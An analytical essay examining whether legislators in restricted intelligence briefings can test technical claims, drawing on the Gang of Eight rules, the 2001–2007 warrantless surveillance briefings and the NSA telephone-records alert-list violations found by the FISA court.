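# Whether briefed legislators can evaluate technical claims made to justify secret action

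## What a secret briefing gives a legislator and what testing a claim requires

Congress oversees American spy agencies and their secret operations mainly through two committees, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. It created both in the 1970s, after its investigators documented a pattern of misconduct by the agencies. Committee members question officials in closed session, read classified documents in secure rooms and write the bills that authorize the agencies' budgets.

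Officials often justify secret action to these members with a technical claim, meaning a statement about how a system works, how well it works or what it could do. An official might say that a surveillance program collects only foreign messages, or that a cyber weapon cannot spread beyond its target. Testing such a claim takes specialist knowledge or data. Few members have the knowledge, and in briefings on the most sensitive programs they usually have no expert with them. A legislator learns from such a briefing that a program exists and what its sponsors believe about it, but gets much less help in finding out whether they are right.

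### How Congress learns of secret action

Covert action is government activity abroad meant to influence events while the government's role stays hidden. The governing section of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, forbids it until the president has determined, in a document called a finding, that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing (in an emergency, within 48 hours of the decision), name the agencies taking part, and disclose any significant role for outsiders. The president must normally report it to both intelligence committees before the action begins. Either committee may then request any material the agencies hold on the action, but the agencies must provide it only to the extent that protecting sources and methods allows. A finding need not include evidence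 that the action will work, so a committee that wants test results or error rates has to know to ask for them.

An exception lets the president tell only the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013), a paper for the Congressional Research Service (the nonpartisan research arm of Congress), traces the exception to the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. President Jimmy Carter had kept the plan from the committees because he feared a leak. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress wrote the Gang of Eight into law that year. In 1991, the legislators negotiating a later bill wrote in their report, but not in the statute, that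 presidents should use the exception only for actions of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life.

In 2009 the House committee tried to transfer the decision from the president to the committees. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes. The president must now give written reasons for limiting notice. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to every member of both committees or explain to the eight why he will not. Meanwhile, the other committee members learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. Erwin found the record of compliance with the Gang of Eight rules unclear.

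For some sensitive intelligence collection programs, officials brief only the Gang of Four, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. No statute or committee rule provides for this, but the practice is older than the committees, and their leaders have generally accepted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013). The Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) adds that officials also brief the Gang of Eight on sensitive matters other than covert action, again without a basis in statute, and that each agency decides which of its own activities it must report.

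Openly acknowledged military operations fall outside the covert action rules, but presidents often tell the same eight legislators about them. Practice in 2026 has been uneven. ABC News's *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified* reports, citing sources, that the eight were not briefed before American forces struck Venezuela in January and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Before the February strikes on Iran, according to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned the members and reached seven of them; the House speaker said they had also had a detailed briefing earlier that week. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that lawmakers and their staffs also briefly stopped receiving routine intelligence reports from the office of the director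 of national intelligence after the June 2025 intervention in Iran and again after Maduro's capture. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*), so the committee chairs will soon change, but the Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party because the law assigns its seats by office.

### Inside a restricted briefing

A restricted briefing is a classified briefing limited to a few named members, usually without staff and often without notes. Observers described the early Gang of Four sessions as oral and often cursory. Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members briefed this way could not take notes, consult their counsel or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Representative Silvestre Reyes, a later chairman, said he could not bring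 a lawyer or a subject expert, and that the administration and the agencies "called the shots". In a 2009 memo for Harvard's Belfer Center, Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz report that critics of the Bush administration made the same complaint and thought officials had limited the briefings on purpose to prevent effective oversight.

Much of this is convention. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that clearly bars the chairs and ranking members from sharing what they hear with their committees, and none that sets out when cleared staff may see it. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that Congress might not need a new law to share briefings more widely. There is precedent for doing so. Bayh recalled that he and Senator Barry Goldwater kept some of what Carter told them to themselves and took other matters to the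 full committee. But officials decide how much to volunteer, so a chairman who breaks with the convention risks hearing less next time. Reyes evidently did not feel free to break with it.

Congress cannot veto a covert action, and Senator Howard Baker made sure this was explicit in the 1980 law. After a briefing, a member can object in person, and some observers think a president would hesitate to go ahead over the objections of the eight. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. A member can also object by letter, as Harman did and as Senator John D. Rockefeller IV did over warrantless surveillance.

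Control over funding offers more leverage, though it works slowly. Officials usually start a covert action with money from a CIA contingency reserve that Congress has already filled, so the action can begin without a vote. But the reserve generally needs refilling every year, and the law forbids agencies to spend on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. To use that power, the eight would have to persuade committee colleagues to withhold money, which means telling them at least something about the secret. Erwin reports that some observers think the leaders' influence depends at least as much on their capacity for oversight as on their legal authority.

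### What it takes to test a claim

The Congressional Research Service (2018) framework for assessing a covert action asks members of Congress to consider the premises behind the action, its effect on national security, its operational viability, its cost and its possible unintended consequences. An updated version (2019) applies the same questions to clandestine intelligence work that might shape conditions abroad. The list is sensible, but several of its items are in effect technical claims, and they differ a good deal in how hard they are to check.

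Suppose officials tell eight members about a program that secretly copies foreign shipping records and uses software to pick out cargoes of weapons parts. (The program is invented, as are the figures that follow.)

*How the system works.* The officials say that the software keeps only the records of foreign firms and deletes everything else within a day. A tester first has to define the terms, including whether the American subsidiary of a foreign company counts as a foreign firm and whether "deletes" covers backup copies. The tester then needs the method (the design documents, the code and the operators' instructions) and logs of what the system took in, because a system can unintentionally depart from its design. An engineer who works for neither the agency nor its contractor could probably settle the question in days or weeks. Claims of this kind are the easiest of the three to test, because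 the system exists and somebody can inspect it.

*How well it works.* The officials say the program found 40 illegal cargoes. This is an effectiveness claim, meaning a claim that a secret program produced results that the government would not have obtained without it. Such a claim can be accurate and still mislead. If the software flagged 8,000 cargoes to find those 40, then 199 of every 200 flags were wrong. If customs officers already had tips about 34 of the 40, the program contributed only six. A tester needs all the flags, the file on each success and some estimate of the illegal cargoes the program missed. The tester should also choose which files to open, since an agency asked for examples will offer its best ones. Working out who knew what, and when, may take months.

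Officials may instead make a capability claim about what a weapon or an AI model can do under stated conditions, for example, that the software catches 95 percent of such cargoes. The conditions need the closest reading, because a figure from a trial on records that the builders selected may not hold in a busy port. An outside tester would want to repeat the trial on records the builders had never seen.

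The officials say that if the program stops, parts for a bomb will get through by spring. No inspection can settle this, because nobody can observe what would happen without the program while it continues. Only the reasoning can be tested. The officials need to specify the event, its date, its probability and what the agency would do if the program stopped. The tester then examines each step from the present threat to the predicted harm, including the often unstated assumption that no other source would catch the shipment. Useful data include the record from before the program began, what happened during any interruption, and how the same forecasters' earlier warnings turned out. The tester has to know the other ways of finding cargoes as well as this one. Time is the worst problem here, because a warning of imminent harm also gives the listener a reason not to wait for the test.

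Testing a technical claim requires a precise statement of it, the method behind it, the underlying data, a competent person with no stake in the answer, and time. A short oral briefing without staff falls short on all five. The lack of notes may do more damage than it appears to, because a member without a record of the official's words cannot check them against what later comes out. The covert action law requires the president to record which members received a finding and on what date, but not what the briefers said about it.

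The hour-long briefing can still be useful. If a member asks how many flags were wrong and the official does not know, the member has learned something. But the member has to think of the question, and the answer comes from the same official who made the claim.

### Why the committees lack expertise

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has studied why members often fail to think of it. Her essay *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) draws on committee records and more than eighty interviews with intelligence officials, legislators and staff. She grants that executive secrecy matters but puts much of the blame on Congress.

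Legislators can bring expertise with them, acquire it by long service or hire it. Of the 535 members of the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010, Zegart found two who had ever worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, by contrast, typically a third or more of the members had military experience. Long service is rare as well. She counted the members who had stayed on a committee for at least five Congresses, or ten years, between 1975 and 2008:

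| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |

Term limits explain part of the gap. The House has limited service on its intelligence committee since 1977, while the Senate dropped its own limit in 2005. Former Senator Bob Graham told Zegart that learning the basics took about half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate committee did not add staff to compensate, and its full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007. The agencies and the Justice Department had also kept Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, from auditing the CIA for more than forty years.

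Incentives explain why Congress tolerates this. Work on intelligence brings no jobs to a district, voters rarely ask about it, and members cannot describe it to them. One staffer guessed that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material. When Farrell interviewed Zegart before the 2022 midterm elections, she still listed the House term limit among the obstacles, along with weak incentives and the agencies' advantage in information.

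She also describes a case in which the Senate committee lacked power rather than expertise. It voted twice, with support from both parties, to kill a classified satellite program. Press reports put the program's cost at $9.5 billion, up from $5 billion, and said that it could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriations committees, which control the money, kept funding it. With staff, documents and years to work, the full Senate committee had apparently reached a judgment on a technical system but could not enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* reports that some blame the overlap among committees for leaving the intelligence committees with little authority and too little expertise, while others think that more committees bring more awareness.

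Zegart's figures are more than fifteen years old, and they describe whole committees, whereas restricted briefings go to the leaders. A career in an intelligence agency is also a rough proxy for technical competence, since a former case officer may know little about encryption. Her central point holds despite these limits. She expects that oversight would hardly improve even if the executive branch told Congress everything at once, because "briefings are only as good as the questions asked in them".

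### The case for keeping briefings small

Secrecy is the oldest argument for small briefings. During his confirmation as CIA director, Leon Panetta told the Senate that when disclosure would put lives at risk, it might be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders, and that he would agree with them on when to tell everyone else. After the Iran rescue attempt, a senior Republican on the Senate committee had said more bluntly that the more people a president tells, the greater the danger of losing lives.

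This leads to an argument about candor. Officials who fear a leak will say less to a large audience, or nothing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes deep distrust of Congress in the agencies, where many assume that it cannot keep secrets and will never fully appreciate their work. That distrust may be unfair, but it affects what legislators hear. On this view, the realistic alternative to telling eight people is telling Congress nothing beforehand, as Carter did in 1980. Bayh, who was furious at being left out, argued for a smaller group for this reason. The Venezuela operation supports the argument only in part. President Trump had said weeks earlier that he would not brief lawmakers before a land operation because they might "leak", which confirms that the fear affects conduct, but having a group of only eight did not get them a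 briefing beforehand.

Defenders also point to the expertise and seniority of the eight. The Senate report on the 1980 law credited the committee leaders with "special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters", and senior members can take concerns directly to the president. A review of the book *Congress Overwhelmed* in The Cipher Brief gives this argument some historical support. It describes how a few powerful chairmen picked the members of four subcommittees, set the agendas and led the work, and it disputes the usual view that early oversight of the CIA barely existed.

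Seniority and judgment help a legislator greatly in deciding whether an operation is worth its diplomatic risk, or whether an official seems to be hiding something. They help much less in evaluating an error rate. The need for secrecy is a strong argument against telling every member of both committees. The risk of telling one cleared engineer is harder to judge, because the briefers, their superiors and eight politicians already know the secret. Proposals to admit such advisers depend largely on how much risk that would add.

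## The warrantless surveillance briefings, 2001 to 2007

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for American intelligence, to conduct surveillance inside the United States without court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required a special court to approve such surveillance. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, had told the White House that he could do nothing more against terrorism within his existing authority. When officials asked what he might do with more authority, he described what would be useful and technically feasible, and his description became the basis of the program.

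Much of what is public about the program comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008 from the inspectors general of five agencies, who audit their agencies and investigate their conduct. They published a short version, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Inspectors General, 2009), and sent a much longer classified one to the intelligence and judiciary committees. The government released a redacted copy of the longer version in April 2015, after The New York Times sued for it. Savage (2015) described its contents in the Times article *Declassified Report Shows Doubts About Value of N.S.A.'s Warrantless Spying*.

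According to the longer report by the Inspectors General (2009), the NSA intercepted the content of international telephone calls and internet messages. It also collected metadata, the records of which numbers and addresses had been in contact. Bush renewed the program, code-named Stellarwind, every 30 to 60 days for more than five years. In December 2005 the Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping, and Bush confirmed that part of the program. The NSA's collection came under court orders in stages between 2004 and 2007, and the last presidential authorization expired in February 2007.

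### What the committee leaders heard

Hayden and White House officials first briefed Congress on the program on October 25, 2001, when they met with the four leaders of the intelligence committees: Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss, and Senators Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. By the NSA's count, Hayden and his successor, Keith Alexander, gave about 49 briefings to members and staff between that day and January 2007, only 17 of them before the newspaper stories of December 2005. Hayden told the Inspectors General that nobody at these briefings ever suggested that the NSA should stop.

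Individual members attended far fewer than the seventeen briefings held over four years. John Negroponte, then director of national intelligence, later supplied a list of dates. Emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), a post on a blog fiercely critical of the program, examines that list. According to the list, Representative Jane Harman and Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrats on the two committees from 2003, attended five sessions between January 2003 and September 2005. Bush renewed the program about twenty times in the same period.

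According to Harman, officials told her in a January 2003 session that the NSA was tracking al-Qaeda's communications through access points inside the American telephone network, and that the terrorists would abandon those channels if they found out. Officials also assured her that the program was legal and that the most senior Justice Department officials conducted a full legal review every 45 to 60 days. She could not discuss this with anyone, including her colleagues and the committee's professional staff. Her account does not mention bulk records, but she wrote it in 2008 to defend her record, when much of the program was still secret, so the omission does not prove that the briefers left them out.

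The assurance about legal review is easier to check, and it was badly misleading. At that time John Yoo was the only lawyer who knew about the program in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law permits. Even his supervisor did not know. Attorney General John Ashcroft had approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program, and he wrote in 2004 that he had been certifying renewals under a "misimpression" of some of its activities. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on Yoo alone "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that it contributed to a legal analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed.

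CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* collected several other leaders' recollections from the week after the wiretapping became public. Graham remembered hearing about changes to international surveillance that "seemed fairly mechanical", and nothing about spying on people inside the United States. He may have been thinking of an earlier conversation. On October 2, 2001, two days before Bush authorized the program, Hayden had told the House committee in person and senators by telephone about a smaller expansion under his existing powers. Former Senator Tom Daschle, who had led the Senate Democrats, said officials had left out key details about the program's scope, and his successor, Harry Reid, said much the same about the single briefing he received.

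These were all Democrats, who had an obvious reason to distance themselves from the program. But Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican who had been in the Gang of Eight in the 1990s, made a similar complaint in June 2006. In a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), which he chaired, he wrote that "even that group gets very little information". He added that the administration had agreed to inform the full intelligence committees only to get Hayden confirmed as CIA director.

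### Rockefeller's letter and Roberts's reply

On July 17, 2003, Rockefeller attended a briefing with Cheney, the director of central intelligence, the director of the NSA, Senator Pat Roberts (the Republican chairman of his committee) and the leaders of the House committee. He sent Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. He said he could not settle his concerns without more information and independent legal or technical advice. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a passage from his book *State of War* quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

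Rockefeller wrote in his letter that the meeting had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project under John Poindexter to search large collections of data for signs of terrorism. The Senate voted the next day to cut off the project's funding. Rockefeller had apparently gathered from the briefing that the NSA was sifting records on a large scale, and it was in fact collecting Americans' telephone and email records in bulk. He could tell roughly what kind of system this was, but he had no way to find out how much it collected or how well it worked.

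It is unclear how long he had known. His staff told UPI in 2005 that he first heard of the program on the day he wrote, but Negroponte's list also has him at the January briefing.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, and Roberts responded immediately. The Washington Times (2005) quotes him as having "no recollection of Senator Rockefeller objecting to the program" at the many briefings they had both attended. He said he remembered Rockefeller expressing support for it to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. If Rockefeller had concerns, Roberts said, he could have raised them with him or with the other members who knew. He said a senator has considerable tools for influencing the executive branch, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

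The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Rockefeller had written that he could not evaluate the program, which is not quite an objection to it, and he might well have said encouraging things to the vice president while holding that view. In January 2008 he publicly predicted victory for a surveillance bill that the administration wanted. But he begins the letter by saying that he is writing to "reiterate" his concern, which implies that he had voiced it that day, with Roberts in the room. No public record of the conversation exists to settle the matter.

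Roberts was right that he and Rockefeller could have talked. Harman's account of the same briefings contains nothing like Rockefeller's worry about data mining, which suggests that even the few members who knew about the program were not discussing it with each other. But Roberts was not a technician either, and he had heard the same presentation from the same officials. His argument about a senator's power also does not answer Rockefeller's complaint. Rockefeller might have tried to block funding or fight the program in private, but he would first have needed a way to judge whether it deserved that opposition.

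### The White House meeting of March 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003. His replacement on the program, Patrick Philbin, and the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, Jack Goldsmith, read his opinions and found flaws in them. Yoo had argued that FISA did not restrict the president in wartime, without mentioning the law's wartime provision, which lifts the warrant requirement for 15 days after Congress declares war. He had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. By early March 2004, Goldsmith, Philbin and Deputy Attorney General James Comey were telling the White House that parts of the program had to change or stop. Comey was acting in Ashcroft's place because Ashcroft was in intensive care. The program's current authorization was due to expire on March 11.

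On March 9 the White House tried to persuade Comey to recertify the program by showing him its value. NSA and CIA officials had presented on its value at an earlier meeting that day, without him. Comey recalled Cheney telling him that refusing would put "thousands" of lives at risk, but he still refused. The next afternoon, on Bush's instructions, Cheney called the congressional leaders to the White House Situation Room. According to Negroponte's list, this was the full Gang of Eight's first briefing on the program.

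Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later testified that the "consensus in the room" was to continue the activities, at least for now. He also said that the leaders had rejected the idea of emergency legislation. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle all denied that there had been a consensus, and Rockefeller called Gonzales's account "untruthful". Pelosi's spokesman did not dispute that most of those present had supported continuing, but said that Pelosi had dissented and sided with Comey. The Justice Department's inspector general considered interviewing the leaders beyond the scope of his review, so the evidence consists of Gonzales's handwritten notes and the recollections of people with a stake in the matter.

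Even a genuine consensus would have been worth little as a judgment on the program, because the White House had invited nobody from the Justice Department. The leaders heard about the legal dispute and the value of the surveillance from only one side, about a day before the authorization ran out. The next day, FBI director Robert Mueller complained to the White House chief of staff that leaving the department out of the briefing, and then sending Gonzales to Ashcroft's hospital bed for a signature, looked like an attempt to get around Comey.

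Bush renewed the program on March 11 with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Comey saw the president on March 12 and came away thinking that Bush had not fully known about the department's objections. On March 17, within a week of the meeting, Bush ordered changes to some of the activities and ended others that the leaders had supposedly agreed to continue. Most of the substance is still secret, though Savage reports that part of the dispute concerned the bulk collection of email records.

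### The memos behind each renewal

Each renewal was based on a memo assessing the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who wrote the first memos did not know about the program or what the memos were for. The chief of staff to the director of central intelligence then added a closing paragraph, whose original text came from a senior White House official. It stated that the groups in the memo had the capability and intention to attack inside the United States, and it recommended that the president authorize the surveillance. CIA lawyers checked whether the draft made a compelling case. If it did not, they asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions. The director and the secretary of defense signed the final memo, and the Office of Legal Counsel relied on it in deciding whether warrantless searches were still reasonable under the Constitution.

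In 2003, a new counterterrorism center took over drafting the documents, which its staff came to call the "scary memos". The staff understood that a memo describing a threat would probably lead to a renewal. No director of central intelligence ever declined to sign a memo.

The inspector general who reviewed the later memos found the process reasonable, and the analysts said that evidence of a serious threat from al-Qaeda was overwhelming at the time. But the memos were weak grounds for renewing the program. They showed that al-Qaeda wanted to attack the United States, which nobody on the committees doubted. A case for renewing this particular program also had to show that it was finding things other sources missed. The analysts' accounts were less encouraging on that point, since they used only some of the program's information in the memos because other sources were more timely or more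 detailed. A completely accurate memo could therefore leave the main claim about the program's effectiveness untested.

### What the FBI found in its own files

Hayden made that claim often. In December 2005 he told reporters that the program had produced information the government could not otherwise have obtained. At his confirmation hearing in 2006 he said that if the program had existed before September 2001, the NSA would almost certainly have identified and located two of the hijackers. Only the first statement can be tested, and only partly, using the files that FBI agents opened on leads from the NSA.

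In 2004 the FBI general counsel's office sampled leads that the FBI had already investigated to see how many had made a "significant contribution", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* (2015). A lead counted if it had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or develop a confidential informant. For leads from 2001 to 2004, 1.2 percent met that standard. In 2006 the office reviewed every lead from one part of the program between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful.

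Savage describes this second group as leads from the wiretapping. But chapter headings in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a volume of the classified report, list two 2006 surveys as covering leads from telephone and email metadata. The zero may therefore refer to leads from metadata rather than from wiretaps, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either reading.

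It is unclear whether 1.2 percent is a poor result. Mueller thought the percentage of hits was the wrong test, because the FBI had to follow every lead after September 11 and one good lead might prevent a massacre. We also don't know how often ordinary tips from the public, or leads from surveillance under a warrant, met the same standard, so we have nothing to compare the figure with. Some of the low yield may have come from the secrecy rather than the surveillance. The FBI told agents to investigate suspicious telephone numbers without telling them why the numbers were suspicious, and agents complained about the lack of detail.

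The other 82 leads still affected people's privacy. The longer report, as quoted in emptywheel's *Did FBI Stall an IG Review of Innocent Americans Sucked Up*, records that agents investigated many people in the United States who turned out to have no link to terrorism, and kept a significant amount of personal information as a result.

The inspectors general also interviewed about 200 people, read thousands of documents and checked what witnesses told them against an FBI database of the program's leads. Most intelligence officials struggled to name a case in which the program had directly contributed to a success. FBI staff called it "one tool of many". The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA had never set up a way to measure the program's usefulness, so its inspector general could not reach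 a conclusion.

Hayden replied that the NSA disguised the source of its reports to protect the program, so analysts often used its information without knowing where it came from and would naturally underrate it. This is a fair objection to the interviews with analysts, but it has less force against the FBI's count, because the FBI knew which leads had come from the program. The longer report also describes several successful cases, but censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much the program contributed to them.

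### Questions for July 2003

The inspectors general had legal authority and months of access, which no member of Congress had in a briefing. Still, a member could have learned much of what they found by asking fairly simple questions, and the officials at the July 17, 2003 briefing could have answered some of them immediately.

| Question | Where the answer lay in July 2003 |
|---|---|
| How many leads has the FBI received, and how did each one end? | In FBI case files. The FBI's lawyers made their first count the next year. |
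| In each success, what did agents already know from other sources? | In FBI and CIA files. The CIA kept no routine record, so its officials might have had to admit that they did not know. |
| What does the NSA collect besides the communications of suspects? | With the NSA director, who was present. |
| Which lawyers have reviewed the program, and may we read their opinion? | With the Justice Department, where Philbin took his doubts to Ashcroft the following month. |
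| Has a threat memo ever recommended against renewal? | With the director of central intelligence, who signed the memos and was present. |

A senior CIA official eventually answered the second question in May 2006, telling the Senate committee that the program's reporting was rarely the sole basis for a success, though it often played a supporting role. This was far more modest than the public claims, and it came four and a half years after the first briefing. Officials might have refused to answer in 2003, or answered vaguely, but even a refusal would have given Rockefeller a more specific complaint for his letter.

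### Skill, data or someone to consult

Lack of technical skill was the smallest problem here. An engineer would have helped with the third question, because "tracking al-Qaeda communications" can describe anything from tapping a few telephones to copying the records of millions of people, and a layman may not know to ask which. The other questions required no engineering knowledge. The FBI's most damaging figure is a simple fraction that any member could have understood.

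Lack of data was a greater obstacle. The briefers came mainly from the White House and the NSA, which ran the program and believed in it, while the evidence about results was in FBI files. As of July 2003, nobody had tallied that evidence. Without access to the files, even a member with excellent judgment could only have asked for a count and waited.

Still, members first had to think of the questions, and the ban on consulting anyone was probably the biggest obstacle to that. Loosening a similar restriction helped at the Justice Department. For a year and a half, Yoo alone did the department's legal review, and he raised no alarm. After the White House let in Philbin and then Goldsmith, the problems came out within months, and the inspector general linked their discovery to the added reviewers. Neither man was a technician, but they had the documents, time to read them and each other to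 argue with. They also had leverage that an adviser to Congress would lack, because the White House wanted their signature and they could threaten to resign over it.

Harman's own account supports the same conclusion. She had attended five briefings by December 17, 2005, the day Bush confirmed the wiretapping, when she felt free to consult someone for the first time. She called a former general counsel of the CIA and wrote that the call gave her the first inkling that the program did not comply with FISA, though emptywheel doubts that she could have sat through the March 2004 meeting without wondering about the law.

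## The telephone records program, 2006 to 2020

Until May 2006, the NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. That month the program came under the supervision of the FISA court, a special court that oversees surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The court ordered telephone companies to supply the records and renewed its orders about every 90 days. The program stayed secret until June 2013, when The Guardian published an article based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

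The court had several advantages over the briefed leaders of Congress. Officials described the program to its judges in writing and under oath. A career legal staff reviewed each application, and the judges could take testimony from government employees who knew the technical details. For more than two years, the judges still approved a system that did not work as the NSA had described, partly because nobody at the NSA understood all of it either.

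### What the NSA collected and how analysts searched it

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law, allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest account of how the NSA used it. The Board, an independent bipartisan agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy, found that certain telephone companies were sending the NSA nearly all of their new call records every day. The records included the phone numbers on each call, when it was made and how long it lasted, but not what anyone said. Most were for calls within the United States, including local calls.

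The rules required analysts to start each search from a particular number, called a seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with that second group (the third hop). If every number had been in contact with 100 others, and none of the contacts overlapped, a single seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

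Officials could have described the program to a legislator in reassuring terms without saying anything false. The records contained no names, but the government could find the names in a reverse directory or subpoena them. The companies removed the data that would locate a mobile phone, but the NSA had earlier collected some of it as a test, and other details in the records could still indicate roughly where a call came from. The NSA had to delete records after five years, except those that had turned up in a search. The court's orders did not define when a number was "associated with" a terrorist organization, so the NSA wrote its own criteria. A legislator would have had to ask about each point separately.

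### The alert list

The NSA also kept an alert list of telephone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the incoming call records and notified the analysts of any match. In August 2006 the NSA reported to the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the suspicion standard. It wrote that the domestic numbers either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met the standard. Every report to the court through December 2008 included a similar description.

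The description was wrong from the start. The list contained all the numbers that interested the analysts, whether or not anyone had approved them. On January 15, 2009, it held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them, about 11 percent, had met the standard.

Justice Department lawyers discovered the error through a briefing at the NSA on January 9, 2009, which covered the alert list among other parts of the program. They emailed the agency the same day to confirm that they had understood how the list worked. Six days later the department notified the court of a violation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*, a case summary, notes that the NSA's searches contradicted sworn statements by several executive branch officials. On January 28 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded the name of everyone in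 the executive branch who had known that the list included unreviewed numbers, and the date each had found out.

The NSA told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that some of its staff had thought the restrictions applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in particular databases, and not to records as they arrived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the court's *Order* (2009), dated March 2, that this explanation "strains credulity". On that reading, the NSA could have avoided the restrictions through its own choices about where and when to store the records.

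A lawyer at the NSA drafted the first of the false reports in August 2006 and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the passage on the alert list. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that the reviewers had apparently used the same terms to mean different things without realizing it. He added that there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of how the system fitted together.

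The alert list was not the only problem. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records without realizing they had access to them, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to turn on access deliberately, but one analyst failed to install the change and made more unapproved searches. Two others then used 280 more unapproved numbers over about six weeks, apparently with the new software working. In February 2009 an internal review found a separate tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

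Walton concluded that the privacy rules, which the government itself had proposed, had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred its analysts from searching them without the court's permission in each case, unless somebody's life was in immediate danger. Before regular searches could resume, the NSA had to finish reviewing the whole system and swear that it had tested its repairs and that they worked.

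### Briefers who do not know

The main worry about the earlier warrantless program was that officials knew more than they told the committee leaders. The alert list is a harder case, because complete candor would not have helped. If a member had asked in 2007 how many of the numbers on the list met the legal standard, officials would presumably have said all of them, as they told the court, and they might well have believed it.

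An engineer sitting beside the member would not have changed this answer. To find the error, the engineer would have needed to compare the alert list with the list of approved numbers. That is not difficult with access to both lists, but someone has to suspect that a sworn description needs checking, and the judges evidently did not. Walton wrote that, given the size of the program, the court had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor it.

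He also cited a separate case in which the NSA had described to another judge, at a hearing in August 2008, the filters meant to stop it from collecting too much. The description did not allow for someone setting up a filter incorrectly. The following January, the NSA discovered that the filter at one site had not worked since the site opened, four weeks before the hearing. If the judge had asked whether the system had a filter, the NSA could truthfully have said yes. A more useful question would have been when somebody had last tested the filter and what the test had found.

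Questions about how the briefer knows something are useful for a legislator without technical training, because they require no knowledge of the system and "nobody has checked" is an informative answer. That answer would have been correct in early 2009. Walton found that no one inside or outside the NSA could state with adequate certainty whether the agency was following the rules.

The episode also counts somewhat in favor of briefings, since a briefing started the process that exposed the problem. But the Justice Department lawyers were better placed than a member of the Gang of Eight. Their work involved the court's orders, so they could compare what they heard at the NSA with what the agency was supposed to be doing. They also wrote down their understanding immediately and asked the NSA to confirm it. This requires no technical skill and would add little to the risk of a leak, but it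 is hard for a member who cannot take notes or consult staff.

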